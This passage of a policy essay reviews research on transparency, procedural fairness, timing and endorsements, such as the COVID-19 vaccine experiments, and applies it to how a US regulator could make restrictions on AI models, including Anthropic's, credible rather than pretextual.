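The Dutch students hardly reacted, although they rated their government as less competent after reading about poor results than after reading about good ones. Openness did not significantly improve ratings in either country for honesty, the quality most relevant to pretext. The researchers suggest that Koreans expect more of authority, but this is only one possible explanation, because each Korean comparison involved only about 50 students and the topic and level of government differed between the two countries.

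A right to information may not reassure people either. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin told some participants about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act, which Protect Democracy used to request the federal AI framework. These participants trusted government agencies no more than a control group did, and sometimes slightly less.

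The kind of openness matters too. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that, for decisions affecting people's daily lives, officials who decided behind closed doors and carefully explained their reasons afterwards gained about as much acceptance as officials who opened the whole process. Full openness did better only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, adds that the effect may depend on the policy area. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) explains that where more money could solve the problem, a frank discussion of trade-offs may strike people as taboo and make the decision seem less legitimate. An AI regulator could provoke this reaction by publishing how many deaths from cyberattacks it had weighed against a model's benefits.

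### Fair treatment and unwelcome decisions

The American psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known advocate of the view that fair treatment helps distrustful people accept a restriction they may dislike. In 1984 he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and he interviewed about half of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, views of these institutions depended more on whether their treatment had seemed fair than on whether they had won. However, the survey could not rule out that people who already respected the police were more inclined to consider them fair.

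Australian researchers tested the idea in a randomized trial in Queensland. At 30 of 60 roadside breath-testing operations, officers followed a script to explain why they were there, ask for drivers' views and thank them. Drivers who heard the script rated the police as fairer, though only about 13% returned the questionnaire. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers who got the fairer treatment were, if anything, less satisfied.

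The most serious challenge comes from Peter Esaiasson and colleagues in Sweden, who directly compared the effects of procedure and outcome in a series of vignette and field experiments. A fair procedure made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more.

If that holds for AI, a regulator shouldn't expect good procedure to win over a restricted company's admirers. Good procedure may do more to persuade people with no strong view of the company, who are likely to outnumber its admirers.

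### A vaccine a week before the election

Fears that President Trump would force a COVID-19 vaccine through before the 2020 election let researchers study suspicion of a pretext. *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows* (Cummings 2020) describes two randomized survey experiments that Scott Bokemper and colleagues at Yale ran on national samples of voting-age Americans. In the first, people read that the government had approved a vaccine a week before the election (October 27), a week after it (November 10), or on December 15.

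People were 4.2 percentage points less willing to be vaccinated within three months if approval came before the election than if it came on November 10, a relative fall of 14%. Among Democrats the fall was 8.2 points. Waiting until December raised willingness by another 1.7 points. Only the date differed, so people were probably drawing conclusions about motive. They were roughly applying the counterfactual test, with very little information.

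Real opinion followed a similar course. *Does Policy Uncertainty Boost Vaccine Hesitancy?*, a study of the same months, found that reluctance to be vaccinated rose sharply from late August to early October 2020, mainly among people who had initially trusted the government and vaccines the most. The plausible triggers all involved the FDA or the election. The University of Washington's *Timing of COVID-19 Vaccine Approval and Endorsement by Public Figures* (2021) notes the same pattern in the Yale data, where people with high confidence in vaccines were especially sensitive to the political context.

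This suggests that suspicious timing mostly reduces trust among a regulator's supporters, since others have little trust left to lose. Good procedure may therefore be better at keeping trust than at winning it back. The stricter guidance that the FDA published that October could have helped it keep trust, but the surveys can't isolate that effect.

People are also poor at predicting what would persuade them. Before the FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021, three in ten unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get it. First doses then slowed (ContagionLive's *Did Full FDA Approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech Vaccine Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations?*), and researchers found the approval had not swayed the unvaccinated (University of Utah's *How FDA approval affected vaccine uptake* (2022)). A poll in which people say they would trust an AI regulator if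 it appointed outside evaluators deserves the same doubt.

### Politicians and information

In the second Yale experiment, an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, made people 14.1 points more willing to take a vaccine than one from Trump did. Trump's support raised confidence among Republicans and sharply lowered it among Democrats.

A much larger project, *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), has since found the same weakness in political endorsements. It included ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, Trump's endorsement lowered willingness to be vaccinated by 9 points on average, while Fauci's raised it by 5.5. In spring 2021, among people still unvaccinated, endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered it by about 10 and 11 points, and Fauci's endorsement no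 longer helped. Trump had attacked Fauci in the meantime, but the second group was also more resistant than the first, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

Facts and official guidance were more persuasive. A message about the expected winter surge and the benefits of a booster raised willingness to get one by more than 8 points, with similar increases in both parties. Telling people that the CDC recommended a mask policy raised support for it by 6 points in one experiment and 1.5 in another. Several other messages had no effect.

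The government defended its restrictions on Anthropic mostly through politicians and their allies, such as President Trump, Pete Hegseth and David Sacks. If the vaccine results are any guide, they were among the worst people to make the case, even if everything they said was true. A career tester reading out the scores of five rival models would probably have persuaded more people.

### Endorsements against interest

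Some endorsers are more convincing because their endorsement goes against their own interests. In the 2010 debate over Barack Obama's health reform, the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the rumor that the law would create "death panels" to decide who received care. A correction from a Republican politician, whose party benefited from the rumor, made people more willing to reject the rumor, whatever their own politics.

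Likelihood ratios apply to endorsements as well as procedures. The figures below are invented, and the reader again starts by assuming a 20% chance that the regulator is honest.

| Who says the restriction is justified | Chance if honest | Chance if pretext | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator from the president's party | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| A rival of the restricted company | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
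| The restricted company itself | 30% | 15% | 2 | 33% |
| A foreign testing institute | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| A group that is suing the government | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |

A rival's approval is weak evidence that a restriction is justified, because the rival gains customers from it. For the same reason, a rival's protest that the restriction is unfair is strong evidence against the regulator. The restricted company loses sales by admitting that its product is dangerous, which makes the admission more credible, but it may also confess to get the order lifted, so its admission would carry more weight after the restriction had ended.

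In the June dispute, Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak despite its large investment in Anthropic. The warning went partly against Amazon's own interests, so its concern was more likely to be sincere. But that doesn't show that the government was right to act against Anthropic alone.

Endorsements from the government's critics are the most valuable and the hardest to get. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, which is more persuasive than any White House statement. It could not go further because it had not seen the evidence. To get a stronger endorsement, a regulator has to show critics the evidence, including the results for rival models.

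Groups from both parties can vouch for a restriction together, which gives each side's supporters someone they can believe. The left-right coalition that asked for the federal framework might do this if it read the framework. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* describes a focus group of Republicans who ignored advice from politicians of their own party but were receptive to five factual claims from an expert. A trusted politician can sometimes help. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* cites a large trial in which advertisements featuring Trump's Fox News endorsement of the vaccine raised vaccination at a cost of about $1 per person, although the paper's own experiment gave mixed results.

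The evidence that endorsements from foreign bodies persuade people is modest. In an experiment in Canada, Japan and the United States in late 2020, an endorsement by the World Health Organization made people willing to be vaccinated sooner. *Assessing WHO's influence* reports that the effect was about as large as that of an endorsement by the CDC, Oxford University or the Gates Foundation, and that it shrank as other bodies added their endorsements. A confirmation from the UK AI Security Institute might therefore help about as much as one from a respected American body, and a fifth institute's confirmation would add little to the first four.

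Professional associations may be better able than government agencies to persuade a distrustful public. According to CIDRAP's *Poll*, if the American Medical Association and the CDC disagreed about a vaccine's safety, 34% of Americans would follow the association, 15% would follow the CDC, and about half would follow neither.

An official can also ask many critics for an endorsement and publicize only the ones who agree. Suppose he asks 20 critics, each with a 2% chance of endorsing a pretext. There is a 33% chance that at least one will. An honest regulator who asked 20 critics would almost certainly get at least one endorsement too, so the likelihood ratio of a publicized endorsement drops from 15 to about 3. The regulator should therefore name its reviewers before they see the evidence and publish what all of them conclude.

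### Reassurance and deserved trust

A procedure fails if it calms people without limiting what the regulator can do, so some of the successful experiments are worrying. De Fine Licht and her colleagues found that a careful explanation after a closed meeting satisfied people about as well as full openness did, but an official with a grudge can also write a careful explanation. The Australian drivers liked the police better after hearing a script that changed neither the officers' powers nor the drivers' chances of being tested. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned in a 2005 review that people's desire for fair treatment makes them vulnerable to officials who let them speak and then ignore what they say.

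Trust in a regulator is deserved if people would withdraw it when the regulator misbehaved. Researchers should therefore measure how much trust depends on the regulator's honesty, rather than its average level. Suppose 40% of people believe a restriction is justified, whether it is honest or a pretext, and a polished statement raises this to 55% in either case. Suppose that publishing the test results of every comparable model instead raises it to 60% when the restriction is honest, and lowers it to 20% when a favored company's model did just as badly and was not restricted.

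Publishing the results helps people tell honest restrictions from pretextual ones, and the statement does not. If the two kinds were equally common, though, publication would leave average trust at 40%, so a pollster who looked only at the average would conclude that it had achieved nothing and recommend the statement.

A fall in trust after disclosure can be good news. When Korean students read that a policy had produced poor results, they reasonably rated the government as less competent. In the Dutch experiment, every agency had a sound reason for its sanction, so the results don't show whether respondents would have noticed an unsound one. A better test for AI would show people a mixture of honest and pretextual restrictions, each with the same kind of published record, and count how often they could tell them apart.

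Some constraints bind officials without reassuring the public. Few citizens would understand a cryptographic commitment to secret thresholds, and a poll might show that it had no effect on trust, but it would still constrain the official. The public can benefit because people who do understand it, such as journalists, judges and rival engineers, would raise the alarm if the official broke it.

### From vaccines and local government to AI

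The vaccine studies concern a choice people had to make about their own bodies. Most citizens don't have to do anything in response to an AI restriction, so they have less reason to study the evidence and more reason to adopt their party's view. Political cues would therefore influence them more than they did with vaccines, and facts would influence them less. Views of federal agencies already differ sharply by party. In spring 2026, 14% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans approved of what the public health agencies had been doing, according to PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*.

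AI has no equivalent of the family doctor, whom 87% of people trust and who can explain a decision in person. Most Americans have probably never heard of the Commerce Department's testing center. In the Dutch study, the financial regulator was the least familiar of the three agencies, and only 28% of respondents said they had a reasonable idea of what it did. It was also the one for which disclosure had no clear effect. The researchers suggested that its field may be too abstract and technical, a description that also fits AI evaluation.

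The effect of timing is the finding most likely to carry over to AI, because it depends on suspicion of politicians rather than on anything particular to medicine. An order against a critic's AI model in the last week of a campaign would probably arouse the same suspicion as a vaccine approval on October 27, even among people who had trusted the regulator until then.

The Dutch respondents also tended to agree more with the decision to punish than with the earlier decision to give a second chance, except in the case of the schools. If Americans feel the same way about AI companies, a restriction may be popular whatever the motive behind it, so public approval would not show that it was honest. In that case, an honest decision to leave a disliked company's model on the market would be the unpopular one.
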